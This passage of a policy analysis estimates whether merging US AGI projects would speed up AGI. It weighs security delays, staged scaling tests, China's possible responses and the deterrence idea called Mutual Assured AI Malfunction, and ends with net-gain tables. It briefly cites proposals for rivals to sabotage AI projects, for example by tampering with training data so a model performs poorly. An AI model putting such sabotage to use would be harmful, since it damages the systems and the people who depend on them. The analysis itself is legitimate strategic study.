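Protecting data centres from missiles would take far longer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Berg and Ho say that building a cluster on the scale of xAI's first Colossus in 16 months is usually considered very impressive. If an ordinary data centre took that long, building it underground would add 32 to 64 months. That delay is several times the seven months the project would gain, so the project would have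 to keep training above ground while the site was built.

Some of this delay would have happened without the merger if the government had imposed strict security on the separate companies anyway.

### Tests that have to come first

Some work takes time however many chips a project has. Berg and Ho's examples are scaling experiments and "derisking runs", in which engineers test a method at a smaller scale before committing to a very large training run. They suggest that this work may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. They do not subtract any time for such work from their two-year acceleration.

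Berg and Ho's proposed run would use about 500 times the compute of Grok 3. If engineers tested their methods at every fourfold increase, they would run four trials, at 4, 16, 64 and 256 times Grok 3's compute. At four months each, including the analysis, the trials would take 16 months, which fits into the two and a half years between Berg and Ho's article and the end of 2027. But the last trial would use about half the compute of the final run. It would occupy every chip in the project for about seven weeks, so the project could not start the final run as soon as it had enough chips.

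Extra chips can also shorten a run instead of enlarging it. A run that takes 100 days would take 22 on 4.5 times as many chips, if they worked together equally well. But if preparation and testing take another 120 days, the whole cycle would fall from 220 days to 142, making development only about one and a half times as fast.

Separate companies have to do these tests too. A merged project could run more of its small experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for a result before designing a test that depended on it.

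### What China might do

Forethought says China could respond to a merger of Western AGI projects by centralising its own, trying harder to steal the merged project's work, or obstructing it, for example by blockading Taiwan. The first two would shrink the American lead, while a blockade could delay AGI.

Suppose China's largest developer has a third of the country's AI chips. Merging all the country's chips would triple that developer's computing power, a gain of about five months in effective compute. The American merger would gain seven months, so the American lead would grow by two months if both mergers went smoothly. If the American merger caused a six-month standstill and the Chinese one a three-month standstill, the United States would gain one month and China two, and the American lead would shrink by a month.

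China may not respond this strongly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr of RAND reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

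More attempts at theft would partly offset the better security of a single project. Forethought points out that these attempts might also come earlier, before the security was ready. One project has fewer security systems to defend than several companies, but it could have more people and buildings than all of them combined.

A blockade of Taiwan would stop most deliveries of advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". If computing power stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold a year, each year of blockade would bring only about five months of normal progress. At that rate, a 13-month blockade would cancel the gain from merging. The loss would be larger if researchers needed more chips to keep finding better algorithms.

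But a blockade would hurt separate companies too, so only the added risk of one counts against a merger. If a merger raised the chance of a two-year blockade by ten percentage points, the average loss would be a little over a month. Slowing an AI project with a blockade would also be very damaging to China, which would risk a war and lose its own supplies from Taiwan.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

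*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a national project would provoke attacks that could cancel any gain in speed. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a country that lost control of one could endanger everybody, so a rival would have good reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI laboratory.

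*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a rival would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs poorly. It cites the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If subtle methods failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and suggests that it may postpone superintelligence.

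The threat of sabotage might delay AI even if nobody carried it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which governments keep their own AI weak because they fear an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research.

It is unclear how much of this delay a merger would cause. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter projects from using a fleet of AI systems to design their successors without people. A private company could also provoke an attack by doing this, and a merged project might not provoke one until it did. They also think that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work. The delay might therefore fall mostly between AGI and superintelligence.

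Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone. They argue that giving up a project would leave a country about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so it might as well continue. In his later essay, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so there would be no obvious moment to attack.

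That moment would be hard to recognise even if it existed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would struggle to observe one another's progress. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis finds that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. He also warns that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this taking months or years.

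The number of targets depends on how the government merges the companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a desert compound that satellites could easily find, and a rival might well be able to disable it. But a project that took over the companies' existing data centres would leave the chips spread over dozens of places. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, partly so that attacks would not disrupt American progress. Spreading a project out protects it, but slower connections between sites would waste some of the computing power gained from the merger.

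Rendall and colleagues think preventive attacks are possible but give several reasons to doubt they would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They consider an attack much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project faces a dilemma even if rivals are cautious. They accept race supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If Chinese spies can copy the project's work, the American lead disappears. If they cannot, China has a reason to attack before the project finishes.

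The United States could escape the dilemma if China did not understand how important superintelligence was, but then there would be little reason to race. It could also try to hide its progress, though the buildings, suppliers and electricity use of such a large project would be hard to conceal. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would require a very close race, with no time for caution.

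They think the United States and China could still agree to hold back. In their model, each country scores 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Each therefore does best by doing what the other does, and a project whose declared aim is to beat China would give China a reason to race. But this conclusion depends on the numbers. In another of their examples, American officials decide to build a superintelligence when they see a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't.

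If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, no single step would bring a decisive advantage, so the dilemma would be much weaker. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would let other countries keep up, which would also weaken the argument for racing.

### The net gain

The proposals and their critics mention most of these losses, but rarely say how large they would be.

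| Loss | Effect on the date of AGI | Effect on the American lead | Named by | Size given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the companies | Later | Smaller | Aschenbrenner | A couple of years, including new security |
| Bureaucracy | Later | Smaller | Forethought | None |
| Security rules | Later | Smaller, unless they prevent theft | The Harrises; Katzke and Futerman; Hendrycks and colleagues | Months or years of security research; several extra years to build underground |
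| Tests in sequence | Later than the extra chips suggest | Smaller than the extra chips suggest | Berg and Ho | None |
| China centralises | None | Smaller | Forethought | None |
| China steals more | None | Smaller | Forethought; Katzke and Futerman | None |
| Chip supply blocked | Later | Depends on what China loses | Forethought; Hendrycks and Khoja | Months or years |
| Sabotage | Later | Smaller | Hendrycks and colleagues | None |

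The U.S.-China Commission's recommendation doesn't mention any of the delays that could cancel the gain in speed. Petropoulos and colleagues do consider how long a treaty would take to set up, but none of the proposals estimates the net effect on speed.

A rough calculation is possible for the losses that delay AGI. Suppose, as before, that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from computing power and threefold from algorithms. A merger multiplies computing power by 4.5 but slows the improvement of algorithms to twofold a year, so the project's effective compute grows only eightfold. Its advantage shrinks by a factor of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 every year and is gone after

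ln 4.5 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 3.7 years

The merger would bring forward any milestone less than 3.7 years away and delay any later one. A six-month standstill at the start would cancel most of the gain, even if research then continued at full speed. The table shows how many months earlier (+) or later (−) AGI would arrive under different assumptions.

| Assumptions about the merger | AGI was 2 years away | AGI was 3 years away | AGI was 5 years away |
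|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times the compute, no losses | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Research stops for six months, but chips keep arriving | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Everything stops for six months | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The same, but the leader also learns methods that make its algorithms 1.7 times as efficient | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Everything stops for six months, and the merger brings only 3.5 times the compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
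| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | +6 | +5 | +3 |
| Algorithms improve twofold a year | +4 | +2 | −3 |
| Everything stops for six months, then algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Everything stops for six months, then algorithms improve twofold a year | −2 | −4 | −9 |

If AGI is only two or three years away, the length of the standstill matters most, because a slower pace of research has little time to cause delay. Neither of the slowdowns in the table cancels the gain by itself in that case. If AGI is five years away, the pace of research matters more.

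A fall from threefold to twofold a year would be severe, because research on algorithms would be 37% slower. With a λ of 0.5, the leading company would have to lose about 60% of its researchers to slow down that much. A merged project with four times as many researchers would do so only if its staff became less than a third as productive. A fall to 2.5-fold is easier to imagine, but it would turn the gain into a loss only if the merger also stopped work for several months or AGI was many years away.

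The result also depends on how fast AI is improving when the merger happens. If AI systems had taken over much of the research and algorithms were improving tenfold a year, 4.5 times the compute would save only five months. A six-month standstill would then delay AGI by a month, even if the merger did no other harm.
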